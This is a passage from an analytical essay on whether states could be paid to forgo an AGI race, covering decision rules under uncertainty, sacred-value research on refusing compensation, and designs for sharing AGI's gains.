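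To apply this to the table, suppose a race has a 15% chance of disaster and otherwise a 10% chance of winning, and the rival has a 20% chance of breaking the agreement. Racing then brings 10,000 with probability 8.5%, 10 with probability 76.5% and 1 with probability 15%. With *r*(*p*) = *p*² and every unit of wealth counting equally,

race: 1 + 0.85² · 9 + 0.085² · 9,990 ≈ 80

sign: 1 + 0.97² · 9 + 0.8² · (90 + T) ≈ 67 + 0.64 · T.

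Under Buchak's theory, the state signs for about 20, while one that maximised expected value would ask for 970. The compensation required still rises without limit as the prize grows. For a prize of a million, it would be about 11,200, compared with 106,000 under expected value. Squaring the probability is only an illustration, because nobody has measured a government's *r*.

A cruder approach is to ignore improbable outcomes. The eighteenth-century French naturalist Buffon proposed a threshold of one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day. The St. Petersburg game would then be worth $13, because only the first 13 tosses would count.

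Buffon's threshold wouldn't affect a leading state's 8.5% chance of winning, or the one-in-a-thousand chance of gaining 901,000 in the fat-tailed version of the running example. A threshold of one in 500 would remove the chance of that gain, and the price in that example would fall from 1,000 to about 99. For a small state with a one-in-100,000 chance of being first, Buffon's threshold would remove the prize.

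### Aiming for good enough

The economist Herbert Simon argued that people often "satisfice", meaning that they look for an option that meets some target rather than the best one. If our state wants to keep at least 100, signing achieves that with probability 80% and racing with probability 8.5%, so it signs without payment. If it wants 150, a payment of 50 lets it reach the target by signing, and if it wants 1,000, the payment has to be 900. The payment depends on the target, not the size of the prize, so it is finite unless the target is unlimited.

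Robust decision-making is a method for finding an option that does acceptably under many assumptions, without agreement on probabilities. Suppose experts put the chance of winning a safe race at 1%, 10% or 50%, the risk of disaster at 1%, 15% or 40%, and the chance that the rival complies at 50%, 80% or 95%. Signing offers the better chance of keeping at least 100 in all 27 combinations, though the closest margin is only 50% to 49.5%. With a target of 1,000 and no payment, racing does better in all 27, so the method can settle a disagreement about the odds, but its answer still depends on what the state wants.

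Climate economists use a similar method. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) averages over uncertain numbers within each of 100 model structures, then picks the policy with the smallest maximum regret across them. This favours faster emissions cuts. A similar study of AGI would be harder to trust, because a single growth model with infinite output would make the regret from signing infinite, whatever the results of the other 99.

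The next table shows what each rule implies for a state that counts every unit equally, using the probabilities above where a rule needs them. It also shows the effect of an agreement that the rival is certain to keep.

| Rule | Price if the rival might cheat | Price if the rival is certain to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 970 | 758 |
| Maximin | tie at any payment | 0 |
| Hurwicz, with 10% weight on the best outcome | 9,900 | 901 |
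| Minimax regret | 9,891 | 4,901 |
| Risk-weighted, *r*(*p*) = *p*² | 20 | 0 |
| Satisficing, with a target of 100 | 0 | 0 |

### Can others exploit these rules?

A common objection to abandoning expected utility is that an opponent can lead the chooser through a series of exchanges that leaves it worse off. Suppose a buyer offers three draft agreements whose payments depend on how fast the economy grows.

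| | Slow growth | Steady growth | Fast growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Draft B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Draft C | 3 | 1 | 2 |

A state that uses minimax regret and compares two drafts at a time prefers A to B, since its maximum regret is 1 with A and 2 with B. For the same reason, it prefers B to C and C to A. If the buyer charges 0.1 for each exchange, the state will pay to swap B for A, A for C and C for B. It will then have B again and have lost 0.3.

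It can avoid this trap by comparing all three drafts at once. Each draft then has a maximum regret of 2, so it has no reason to pay to exchange one for another. But its ranking of any two drafts can then depend on which other drafts are available, and a negotiator might add a draft just to change that ranking.

A state that maximises risk-weighted utility can depart from its own plans. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the rival withdraws and the state gets 100. Otherwise the state must choose between a sure 20 and a 40% chance of 100. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², planning to gamble is worth 0.7² · 100 = 49 in advance, and planning to take the 20 is worth 20 + 0.5² · 80 = 40. But if the rival stays in, the gamble is worth only 0.4² · 100 = 16, so the state takes the 20, even though it would have given up as much as 9 beforehand to bind itself to the gamble.

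Defenders of Buchak's theory can reply that a sensible chooser either sticks to its plan or allows for its later change of mind. Sticking to a plan is difficult for a government that may lose the next election, although laws and treaties exist partly to bind successors. Expected utility theory has the same problem, since an agent with unbounded utility will also give something up to prevent its own later choices, as the St. Petersburg game with happy lives showed.

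The effect of a threshold also depends on how analysts divide the outcomes. With a 5% threshold, our state's 8.5% chance of winning counts, and its price is about 970. If its analysts list winning before 2035 and winning later as separate outcomes, each with a 4.25% chance, the threshold removes both and the state signs without compensation. One remedy is to ignore the best and worst 5% of the whole distribution instead of individual outcomes. Winning then keeps 3.5 of its 8.5 percentage points, however the analysts divide it.

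Small risks can also add up. A government that ignores any risk below 1% could approve 100 training runs, each with a 0.9% risk of disaster, and the chance of at least one disaster would be about 60%. It should apply the threshold to the whole programme, but then someone has to decide where a programme begins and ends.

### When should governments plan for the worst?

*Maximin* (Sunstein, 2020) argues that the maximin rule is generally "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" because it is likely to reduce well-being. Sunstein allows exceptions. Sometimes the worst case is bad enough, or its tail fat enough, that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would favour eliminating it. Maximin itself may make sense under Knightian uncertainty, where people can list the possible outcomes but can't assign them probabilities.

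Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, builds on the philosopher John Rawls's three conditions for using maximin. The chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares little for gains above what maximin guarantees, and could hardly accept some of the possible outcomes of the other options. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner gives an example in which one option brings either $100 or a bullet and the other brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If nobody knows the odds, the second option seems wise. Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic, so the chooser still needs a rough judgement of probability.

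Economists object that maximin assumes infinite aversion to risk. Sunstein rejects this because the rule is meant for cases without probabilities, and he doubts that anyone has a sound basis for saying whether AI's chance of causing horrific harm within 50 years is 10% or 60%. He takes more seriously the objection that such ignorance is rare, since officials can often at least place a risk between, for example, 1% and 5%. He also thinks Rawls's conditions make the rule close to trivial, because a society should obviously remove a possible catastrophe if it gives up almost nothing by doing so. But removing AI's worst cases would mean giving up "extraordinary gains" in money, health and safety.

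Sunstein would therefore ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what society loses by avoiding it. For our state, that loss depends on the utility function. Giving up a prize of 10,000 is a huge sacrifice if every unit counts equally but a trivial one if utility is −1/x, so only a state with the −1/x function meets Rawls's condition about gains.

Sunstein's advice changes if the agreement is unreliable. When two options have similar downsides and one has a far better upside, he would choose that one. In the six-case table, that means racing. This advice applies only while the state knows nothing about the odds. If it believes that signing makes a disaster even somewhat less likely, the downsides are no longer similar. Sunstein ends by favouring strong protective measures against a genuine catastrophe of unknown probability when waiting to learn more would be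 imprudent. He names AI as a possible example.

### What official guidance prescribes

In Britain, departments planning significant public spending must follow HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026). It allows analysts to use expected values but warns that estimating the probabilities is "often challenging and subjective". It says they should consider tail risks "proportionately", because ordinary confidence intervals often miss them. They should also calculate switching values, which show how far an assumption would have to change before an option stopped being good value. The break-even risks of disaster calculated earlier are switching values.

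Britain's standard 3.5% discount rate also includes 1 percentage point for catastrophic risk, which HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance: discounting* assumes is 1% a year. Because this reduces the weight of later costs and benefits equally under every option, it can't capture the value of an agreement that makes a catastrophe less likely. Analysts would have to count that benefit separately.

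British climate guidance comes closer to robust decision-making. According to the UK government's *Executive summary* (2025), analysts should plan for 2°C of warming by 2100 and reappraise the preferred option at 4°C if the policy will last beyond 2040. Ministers then choose an option that suits their appetite for risk. Where possible, analysts should also value flexibility. For AGI, this would favour an agreement that states could renew every few years, since they could resume development later but couldn't undo a disaster.

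American guidance is less specific. In 2023 OMB, the White House budget office, told agencies to choose the regulations with the greatest net benefits unless a law required otherwise. It withdrew that guidance in February 2025 and restored the 2003 version, according to *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4*. The 2003 version, as Sunstein quotes it, suggests deferring a decision when data are lacking, but notes that delay has costs too. Legal Planet's *Cost benefit analysis and deep uncertainty* (2022) calls the 2003 advice on uncertain catastrophes vague, and adds that decision scientists have no agreed alternative.

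Officials don't always follow such advice. Britain's National Audit Office, in *Managing uncertainty* (2023), found that planners sometimes overlook wider uncertainties or underestimate their effects, which gives "a false sense of certainty". The Government Actuary's Department, in *Shaping the future of uncertainty* (2026), reports growing recognition that simple benefit-cost ratios can't always capture decisions meant to transform a country. These documents deal mainly with domestic spending and regulation, so they are only indirect evidence of how a cabinet would weigh an offer of compensation for giving up AGI.

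## Will states put any price on sovereignty and national security?

Governments put a price on small amounts of security every year when they limit defense spending, even though spending more would usually make their countries a little safer. But a government that accepts this tradeoff in its own budget may still be outraged if a rival offers it money to give up a strategic technology. Compensation for holding back from AGI could fail for this reason even if buyers could afford it.

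A state that puts a very high price on its independence can behave differently from one that would not trade it for any amount of money. Suppose racing gives a state a 40% chance of staying independent, while an agreement would give it a 39% chance and a payment of 1,000,000. A state that values its independence at 50 million would sign, because the lost percentage point is worth only 500,000 to it. A state that always puts independence first, and considers money only to break ties, would turn down this payment and any larger one. It would sign without any payment if the agreement raised its chance of independence to 41%.

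A state with a very high price and a state that won't sell at any price can look the same from outside. Both will refuse if buyers can't raise enough money to meet the high price, and a state may also pretend that something is beyond price to get a better offer. The best test is whether a state becomes more willing to sell as the offer grows, which happens only if it has a price. If the state finds the offer of money offensive, a larger offer can make it less willing.

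### Why some offers offend people

Psychologists call a value sacred, whether or not it is religious, if people refuse to trade it for material benefits. In *Taboo Trade-offs*, Fiske and Tetlock (1997) describe how most people take offense when asked how much money their children or their loyalty to their country is worth. This is partly because they have no practice at making the comparison. The deeper reason is that making the comparison damages what is being valued, since anyone who names a price for their loyalty has shown that they aren't loyal.

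In this theory, relationships follow four kinds of rules. People may share things freely within a group, defer to rank, return favours in kind, or buy and sell. An offer offends when it follows the wrong rules for the relationship, and putting a price on something people share freely usually offends most. In rural Burkina Faso, neighbours will help build a house without pay, as long as the owner helps them in return. Offering them wages would be an insult, although the same people work for wages elsewhere.

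*The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) reports experiments in which people responded with moral outrage to proposals that put a price on sacred values, and wanted to reaffirm those values. Officials can't avoid such trade-offs altogether, because resources are limited. Fiske and Tetlock expect them to obscure the choice, delay it or pass it to someone else, since explaining it honestly is likely to be the least popular approach.

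### Offering money to settlers and refugees

In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) tested whether people with a stake in a real conflict would give up a sacred value for a large enough benefit. They surveyed 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. All of them opposed the compromises in the study, and 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and around four-fifths of the refugees were absolutists, who said they would do so however much their people gained. Most early experiments had used American students and imaginary situations, and some researchers had concluded from them that people will give up a supposedly sacred value once the benefit is large enough.

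Each participant read one of three versions of a peace deal, chosen at random. The first contained only the compromise, the second added a material benefit, and the third added a symbolic concession by the other side. The table gives one example for each group.

| Group | Compromise | Material benefit | Symbolic concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank | The United States pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return |
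| Refugees | Palestinians give up their right of return | The United States and the European Union pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up what it sees as its sacred right to the West Bank |
| Students | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for 10 years | Israel formally gives up what it sees as its sacred right to the West Bank |

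The material benefit made absolutists angrier and more supportive of violent opposition, although it made other participants less hostile to the deal, as an economist would expect. The symbolic concession roughly halved the odds that absolutist students would express intense anger and disgust, and the odds that absolutist refugees would feel joy at a suicide attack. Participants didn't think the concession made the deal any more likely to succeed, so it seems to have mattered to them for its own sake.

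The sums were small by the standards of compensation for AGI. A billion dollars a year was less than 1% of Israel's output at the time and perhaps a fifth of the Palestinians', whereas Sytsma's estimates of the cost of giving up AI agents start at more than a year's output. The experiments show that adding money to an offer can do harm, but they don't show that a much larger sum would fail. They also measured feelings about hypothetical deals, and someone who is less angry about a deal may still reject it.

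### Iran's nuclear programme

Nuclear technology is a closer parallel to AGI than holy land is. In *Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program*, Dehghani, Atran and colleagues (2010) surveyed 1,997 Iranians online, asking 1,418 about nuclear energy and 579 about nuclear weapons. In the basic deal, Iran and Israel would both surrender their programmes to the United Nations. Other versions added $40 billion for Iran or a threat of further sanctions.

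Only 14% of participants said that Iran should not give up nuclear energy however great the benefits, and 13% said the same about nuclear weapons. In the energy experiment, this minority expected more public anger when the deal came with money or threats. They also approved of the deal less, but that result was weak and would not have been significant in the usual two-sided test. In the weapons experiment, money and threats made no difference. This contrast may be because participants associated nuclear energy more strongly than weapons with national value and with being treated with respect.

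The $40 billion, nearly a tenth of Iran's annual output, did not increase approval among the other 86% either, which should worry a buyer more. They may have doubted that the money would reach them, or cared more about what Israel would give up.

The sample was mostly young, male and well educated, and many participants lived abroad. Sacred values were more common among those inside Iran (15%) than outside it (10%). *Emerging sacred values* (Dehghani, Iliev and colleagues, 2009), a small earlier survey, found that only 8 of 75 Iranians (11%) held the programme sacred, while 52% would accept ending it if the benefits were great enough.

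Iran's leaders called their nuclear programme an inalienable right, yet in 2015 they accepted strict limits on it in return for relief from sanctions. The agreement let Iran keep enriching uranium, so its leaders could say they had not given up the right itself.

### Later evidence

Scott Atran, who worked on all three of these studies, reports in a 2018 Library of Social Science article that material offers can also backfire among Indonesians, Indians and Afghans. Much of this evidence comes from one group of researchers. Their more recent review, *What Sustains Wars*, still warns against trying to buy off committed fighters, but accepts that cost-benefit calculation may also play a large part in conflicts.

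A separate team surveyed Ukrainians, who face an actual threat to their independence. *At any cost* (Dill, Howlett and Müller-Crepon, 2024) covers 1,160 people surveyed in July 2022, and *Do Ukrainians still prefer self-defense against Russia at any cost?* (Dill, Howlett and Müller-Crepon, 2026) covers another 2,580 surveyed about two and a half years later. Participants chose between war strategies that differed in likely outcome, number of deaths and risk of a Russian nuclear strike. In the later survey, 76% to 77% rejected a Russian-controlled government regardless of the deaths or nuclear risk, compared with 79% in 2022. The figure hardly changed even when the strategies involved up to 160,000 military deaths and a 45% risk of a nuclear strike.

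Ukrainians had become somewhat more flexible about territory. With a Russian-controlled government ruled out, 65% insisted on recovering all their territory regardless of the harm, down from 72%. These surveys tested whether people would endure severe harm, which isn't quite the same as whether they would accept payment. But they suggest that a large majority can regard independence as something no payment could buy when a neighbour is trying to take it, while staying more open to compromise on lesser questions of sovereignty.

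Some bargains seem possible even between Israelis and Palestinians. *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict* evaluated 256 possible deals using representative samples of both peoples. Each population as a whole preferred 55 of them to the status quo. The most popular deals offered practical benefits such as freedom of movement, and the common ground also included recognition of Israel as a Jewish nation state. But a deal that appeals to a population as a whole can still enrage its absolutists.

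### Do governments react like their citizens?

A government can sign a deal that some of its citizens will never accept, as long as enough of the others support it. If 14% of voters reject every deal, as in the Iranian sample, a simple majority requires support from 58% of the rest. If 46% reject every deal, as among the settlers, it requires 93%. The United States Senate must approve treaties by a two-thirds majority, so 34 senators who reject every deal could block a treaty regardless of the compensation offered.

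Small groups can have disproportionate influence. Dehghani and colleagues found that Iranians who held nuclear energy sacred tended to be closer to the regime. Ginges and colleagues point out that Hamas won the 2006 Palestinian election with 44% of the vote against 41% for its main rival, so a small shift in opinion could have changed the result.

Leaders may hold sacred values themselves. *Reframing Sacred Values* describes interviews with leaders in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, held to compare their responses with the public's. In 2006 the Hamas spokesman Ghazi Hamad told interviewers that Israel should first apologise for what happened to Palestinians in 1948, "and then we can talk". Isaac Ben Israel, a former Israeli general, wanted Hamas to recognise Israel's right to exist as a Jewish state before any deal. Both men were describing conditions for a bargain rather than refusing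 to negotiate.

The brain research is less useful here. In *Neuroimaging ‘will to fight’ for sacred values*, supporters of the militant group Lashkar-e-Taiba showed less activity in a brain region involved in deliberate control when making choices about sacred values. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* cautions that such studies chose people for their extreme views. Their results may not apply to a cabinet that has weeks to consider an offer and officials to cost it.

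### Can states divide what they are fighting over?

Political scientists have had a similar debate about indivisible issues, disputes that states supposedly can't settle by dividing what is at stake. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, accepts that such issues could cause war in principle but doubts that many exist. Only one prince can sit on the Spanish throne, for example, but the losing side could receive something else in return. States could also take turns or draw lots. When an issue is indivisible in practice, he thinks the cause is mainly domestic politics.

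Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that, because fighting is costly, there is always some agreement both sides would prefer to war, even if the prize is indivisible. Suppose two states have equal chances in a war that would destroy a fifth of the prize. Fighting is then worth 40% of the prize to each, while drawing lots is worth 50%. Similarly, suppose a state has a 10% chance of winning an AGI race if disaster is avoided, and the risk of disaster is 15%. Its overall chance of winning is only 8.5%, so it would do better with a 10% chance in a lottery whose winner could develop AGI slowly and safely. But the loser might not respect the result, and Powell sees this commitment problem as the real obstacle.

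In *Managing Contested Holy Sites*, Dumper reports that the political scientist Ron Hassner calls holy places "non-fungible", meaning that nothing can replace them. Farmland or mineral deposits can change hands for compensation, but believers won't accept another site in place of the one they revere.

Stacie Goddard argues that people make territory indivisible, and that this outcome was not inevitable. Duck of Minerva's *Territoriality and Beyond* (2009) quotes her applying this to Jerusalem, Northern Ireland, Kashmir and Taiwan. According to *Uncommon Ground* (2006), politicians choose their public justifications to gain an advantage in negotiations. Some help each side see the other's claim as legitimate, while others lock both sides into their positions.

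Sosis's *Why Sacred Lands Are Not Indivisible* reports Monica Toft's objection that a belief people have constructed can be as hard to change as a physical fact. Sosis is more hopeful, because people can go on revering an abstract homeland while its borders move. From 1972, Israeli governments described Gaza as eternally united with Israel, but they handed over its government in the 1990s and removed the settlements in 2005. Officials can also disguise a taboo trade-off. During the first Gulf War, Saudi Arabia admitted Jewish American soldiers despite a religious ban, and their identity tags listed them as "Protestant B".

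Most of what AGI might provide is easy to divide, but dominance is not. If Goddard is right, how leaders talk about AGI could affect whether a bargain is possible. A president who has told voters that "whoever wins AI wins" will find it harder to defend an agreement that leaves no country dominant.

### States that have sold sovereign rights

States have often accepted money for territory. Russia sold Alaska to the United States for $7.2 million in 1867, and Denmark sold it the islands that are now the US Virgin Islands for $25 million in 1917. But Denmark turned down $100 million for Greenland in 1946.

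A closer parallel to restraint is the agreement that the Marshall Islands, Micronesia and Palau each have with the United States. These Pacific countries let the United States keep other countries' armed forces out of their territory in return for funding, a promise of defense and the right for their citizens to live and work in America. In 2024 the United States renewed the funding, at about $7 billion over twenty years. But the arrangement arguably makes these tiny countries more secure, since they could not defend themselves against a great power, while China or the United States would give up a real chance of winning the AI race by accepting payment for restraint.

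A new government can also refuse payment for a deal its predecessor made. The United States still sends Cuba about $4,000 a year in rent for its naval base at Guantánamo Bay. Cuba's government has cashed only one cheque since the 1959 revolution, because it considers the lease illegitimate and doesn't want to appear to accept it.

### Is AI becoming a sacred value?

Many governments now want "sovereign AI", which usually means AI that a country can run on its own territory, under its own laws and without depending on a foreign supplier. So far they seem to treat this sovereignty as a matter of degree. Many sovereign AI projects rely on chips from the American company Nvidia because making equivalent chips at home would be too expensive or impossible. A government that accepts this dependence to save money has put a price on part of its sovereignty.

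Nobody seems to have repeated the Iranian experiment with AI, so we don't know how many people in any country would refuse to give it up whatever they were offered. The Iranian case shows that a technology can become sacred to some people fairly quickly. Dehghani and colleagues note that Iran's government linked the nuclear dispute to the struggle to nationalise the country's oil half a century earlier. A government could connect AI to an old national humiliation in the same way, and a foreign offer to pay for restraint might help it do so.

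Advocates of racing who say that national survival is at stake usually want AGI for the protection it would bring. A verified halt by the rival might therefore satisfy them, while someone who valued a national AGI for its own sake would still object to stopping.

### Making an offer that doesn't sound like a bribe

The safest offer is probably a limit that applies to both sides. A treaty that stopped both the United States and China would treat them as equals, rather than treating China as a seller, as an American promise to pay it for stopping would. This follows the rule of returning favours in kind. Fiske and Tetlock illustrate the rule with diplomatic dinners, where an ambassador who accepts an invitation owes one in return, however little she ate. Equal limits aren't enough by themselves, because the basic deal in the Iranian experiment also bound Israel, and those who held nuclear energy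 sacred still disliked it.

Recognition may help, especially if it comes before any discussion of money. A leading state could acknowledge its rival's equal right to develop AI and its equal say in any agreement. Evidence from Ginges and colleagues suggests that this kind of concession works best when the side making it gives up something it also holds sacred. An American president who publicly gave up the aim of AI dominance would be more convincing than one who merely praised Chinese science. China would still need a way to verify the halt.

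Compensation can also take the same form as the thing given up. When Ukraine agreed in 1994 to send its Soviet nuclear warheads to Russia, it received fuel for its nuclear power stations and security assurances that Russia later broke. A state that gave up frontier AI could similarly receive an equal place in a joint laboratory, as well as the access to AI infrastructure that Scher and colleagues' draft treaty offers.

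Money may cause less offense if it serves another sacred value. Scientific American gives the example of selling organs for transplant, which people accept more readily when they hear that it is the only way to prevent deaths. A fund to cure diseases that AGI might have cured could therefore be easier to defend than a transfer to the treasury, even if both cost the buyer the same. Calling a payment by another name is riskier, because domestic opponents will look for the price, and the agreement will be harder to defend once they discover that the government hid it.

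## Can a share of AGI's gains do what a fixed payment cannot?

A fixed payment has to match a prize whose size nobody knows, but a share grows with the prize. Suppose our state, with its 10% chance of winning, holds back in return for a fraction *s* of whatever AGI yields. If it counts every unit equally, it accepts when

s · V ≥ p · V, or s ≥ p.

The prize *V* cancels out, so a 10% share is enough whether AGI is worth 10,000, a million or far more. The two governments have to agree on the odds, but they can disagree about the payoff.

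A share also lets the buyer promise more than it can pay today, because the payment comes out of future gains. If the rival in the running example owns 100, it can't pay a fixed price of 1,000, but it can promise a tenth of a future 10,000. On Russell's figures, a state with a 10% chance of winning would have asked for nearly nine-tenths of the world's current output, permanently, as a fixed payment. As a share, the same price is a tenth of the extra output, and the winner keeps the rest.

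Fat tails don't change this, because the states can compare the two options one prize at a time. Whatever the size of the prize, a sure tenth of it is worth as much on average as a 10% chance of all of it. This assumes that a state's odds of winning don't depend on the size of the prize. In the fat-tailed version of the example, the winner usually gains 1,000 but has a 1% chance of gaining 901,000. A state with a 5% chance of winning the ordinary prize and a 50% chance of winning the enormous one would ask for about 46% of the gains, although its overall chance of winning is about 5%.

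### Why a sure share beats a gamble

A risk-averse state has a utility curve that bends downwards, like those of ln(x) and −1/x, so a straight line between any two points on the curve lies below it. Take the points for losing the race (wealth *w*) and winning it (wealth *w* + *V*). The expected utility of racing lies on the line between them, above the average wealth *w* + *pV*. The utility of having that average for certain lies on the curve, so

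u(w + pV) ≥ p · u(w + V) + (1 − p) · u(w).

The left side is the utility of a sure share equal to the state's chance of winning. This is the same share the state would get on average by racing, but without the risk, so every risk-averse state prefers it. All the states can receive such shares at once, because their chances of winning add up to no more than 100%.

Most risk-averse states would accept much less. With logarithmic utility, our state values racing as much as having 158.7 for certain, so the smallest share it would take is given by

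100 + 10,000 · s = 158.7

s ≈ 0.6%.

For a rival with the same wealth and a 90% chance of winning,

ln(100 + 10,000 · s) = 0.9 · ln(10,100) + 0.1 · ln(100) = 8.759

100 + 10,000 · s = 6,366

s ≈ 63%.

With u(x) = −1/x, our state values racing as much as having 111 for certain, and the rival values it as much as having 918 for certain. This gives shares of 0.1% and 8%, respectively.

| Utility | Smallest share for our state | Smallest share for the rival | Left to divide |
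|---|---|---|---|
| Every unit counts equally | 10% | 90% | 0% |
| ln(x) | 0.6% | 62.7% | 36.7% |
| −1/x | 0.1% | 8.2% | 91.7% |

Under logarithmic utility, the rival could build AGI alone and give our state any share of the gains between 0.6% and 37%, and both would be better off than if they had raced.

A larger prize makes such a deal easier because the two states with logarithmic utility would accept smaller shares. Their minimum shares are 2.7% and 76.5% for a prize of 1,000, but 0.015% and 40% for a prize of a million. Negotiators who disagree about the size of the prize could therefore base the split on the smallest one they think plausible, and that split would still be acceptable if the prize turned out to be larger.

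If every unit of payoff counts equally, the states gain nothing from sharing risk, and the only benefit of a bargain is avoiding the losses racing would cause. Suppose a race has a 15% chance of ending in a disaster that leaves each state with 1, while a careful joint project has a 5% chance. Our state would then accept as little as 8.8% of the joint project and the rival as little as 80.4%, which leaves about 11% to divide.

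Bostrom and colleagues make the same case for insurance on the grounds that nobody yet knows who will build advanced AI, or when. The case weakens as the likely winner becomes clearer. Under logarithmic utility, two states with equal chances would each accept 9% of the prize, leaving 82% to divide. If one of them has a 99% chance, only 4.5% is left. A favourite that expects its lead to grow may prefer to wait, while its rivals have good reason to settle early.

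### When states disagree about their odds

With a share, states argue about their odds of winning instead of the size of the prize, and each has a reason to exaggerate its own odds. If two states value each additional unit of the prize as much as the last, and each thinks it has a 60% chance of winning, together they will demand 120% of the prize.

Risk-averse states can disagree more about their chances of winning and still agree on a split. Two states with logarithmic utility would both accept an equal split of the 10,000 even if each thought it had an 85% chance of winning. With a utility of −1/x, each could be 99% sure of winning and still accept half. In the unequal case, our state might insist that its chance is 30%, not 10%. With logarithmic utility, that would raise its smallest acceptable share only from 0.6% to 3%, which the rival could easily concede.

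Released models and visible data centres help outsiders check such claims. But a state with a secret project might have to reveal it to get a better share, and would then lose any advantage the secrecy gave it.

### Why it matters whether the loser gets a share anyway

Tan shows that an equal split would remove his "suicide region", the range of AGI values at which states deploy at an expected loss. If the follower gets a fraction *S* of the value, leading beats following only when *V* exceeds

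I / ((1 − 2S) · q),

where *I* is the cost of building AGI and *q* is the chance that it is safe. As *S* approaches 50%, this threshold rises without limit, because the winner gets no more than the loser. Deploying is worthwhile for the leader itself when *V* exceeds

(I + (1 − q) · D) / ((1 − S) · q),

where *D* is the cost of a disaster to each state. The table uses the earlier figures: a cost of 10, an 80% chance of safety and a loss of 1,000 from a disaster.

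| Follower's share | States race to deploy above | Deployment pays for the leader above |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12.5 | 262.5 |
| 10% | 15.6 | 292 |
| 25% | 25 | 350 |
| 40% | 62.5 | 437.5 |
| 48.8% | 512.5 | 512.5 |
| 50% | never | 525 |

Sharing 25% of the gains widens the suicide region to a range of 25 to 350, because giving up a quarter of the gains raises the value at which deployment becomes worthwhile. The region closes only when the share reaches 48.8%, and this critical share gets closer to 50% as the disaster gets worse.

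Tan's states need almost half of the gains to hold back, while our state would do so for 10% or less, because Tan's follower gets its share even if it raced and lost. Suppose the loser of a race always receives *s* and the winner keeps the rest. A state that holds back gets *s* for certain. A state that races gets *s* if it loses and 1 − *s* if it wins, so racing is at least as good unless *s* is over 50%. This is true for any odds and any utility curve, as long as racing costs nothing and adds no risk. A share that a state receives only if it holds back can therefore be much smaller, but someone has to verify that the state has stopped.

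Sharing the gains also doesn't address the fear that a rival would build AGI carelessly. Suppose a state thinks its own AGI would be 80% safe and its rival's only 70%. Even if the two split an AGI worth 100 equally, the state still expects to be better off by 95 if it deploys first. To reassure such a state, the agreement would have to give it some control over safety.

### Can a share make a race safer?

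Even when everyone keeps racing, competitors who share the gains have less reason to cut corners. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add a pledge to Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which teams sacrifice safety for speed. Every firm promises to give a fraction τ of its winnings to good causes if it wins. Firms may value these donations less than money they keep, and *g* is the fraction of the value they think they lose by giving it away. The pledge changes the enmity between firms, *e*, to

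e · (1 − τ) / (1 − τ · g).

For example, two firms with an enmity of 0.5 that know each other's capabilities face a 23% chance of disaster if they make no pledge. If they pledge half their winnings and *g* is 0.2, enmity falls to 0.28 and the chance of disaster to 13%. If they pledge everything, the winner is no better off than the loser, so neither firm gains by being careless and the risk disappears.

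Bova and colleagues find that such firms would pledge everything as long as *g* is no more than about 0.4. Firms are more willing to pledge when the race is more dangerous. With five firms and an enmity of 1, each expects so little from the race that it would pledge all its winnings even if it thought 93% of the value would be lost. The pledge could take effect only when every competitor has signed, so that firms don't wait for others to go first.

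A clear leader is harder to persuade to make a pledge. In the model, a firm so far ahead that it can win with perfect safety gains nothing from one. But if competition would otherwise force the leader down to 60% safety and *g* is 0.4, a pledge of 53% would let it be fully safe and raise its expected payoff from 0.6 to 0.79. These results assume that caution can eliminate the risk, which is optimistic given that nobody has built AGI yet.

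In *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, Kapelko (2026) proposes sharing the gains from cooperation instead of the final prize. A "matchmaker" would help AI companies exchange data, computing power and some research, and the companies would split the extra value equally. Because these deals would bring AGI closer, the matchmaker would charge a Pigouvian fee, which is a fee equal to the expected harm from the faster pace. It would spend the money on AI safety research, which would gradually shrink Tan's suicide region.

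Kapelko proves that the region closes in finite time if a small enough share of the research also makes AI more capable. If the share is too large, arranging more deals doesn't help. Even when the region does close, doubling the number of deals shortens the time this takes by only about 30% if safety research starts from a low level.

But the proof also depends on the loser already getting something. If the winner takes everything, the region never closes completely while any risk remains. With the figures used above, a follower's share of 10% would require AGI to be 99.9% safe, and a share of 40% would require 98%. The fee has to reflect the cost of a global catastrophe, so it could easily be larger than the value of the deal, though Kapelko expects the gains from cooperating to exceed any reasonable fee. If the fee were larger, companies would decline to cooperate.

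### Four designs for sharing the gains

The oldest of the main proposals is the Windfall Clause, a promise by AI companies to donate part of any extremely large profits. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) sets out how it might work. Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) proposes instead that people and governments around the world could buy shares in the companies building AGI. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes the philosopher William MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI", a joint project modelled on an international satellite consortium. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, by Dennis and colleagues, considers sharing not only money but also access to AI and the resources for building it.

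| Design | Who benefits | Size of the share | What recipients must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | Humanity broadly | Rises with profits, to at most half of each extra dollar | Nothing |
| Open Global Investment | Anyone who buys shares | Whatever they buy, perhaps up to 20% for one country | Pay; for extra votes, their country may have to accept rules on AI |
| Intelsat for AGI | Members, investors and countries that stop frontier training | 52% for the United States, 15% for other founders, 23% for sale, 10% for countries in good standing | Train no frontier models outside the project |
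| Sharing resources, access or profits | Often poorer countries, possibly rivals | Not fixed | Possibly meet safety standards |

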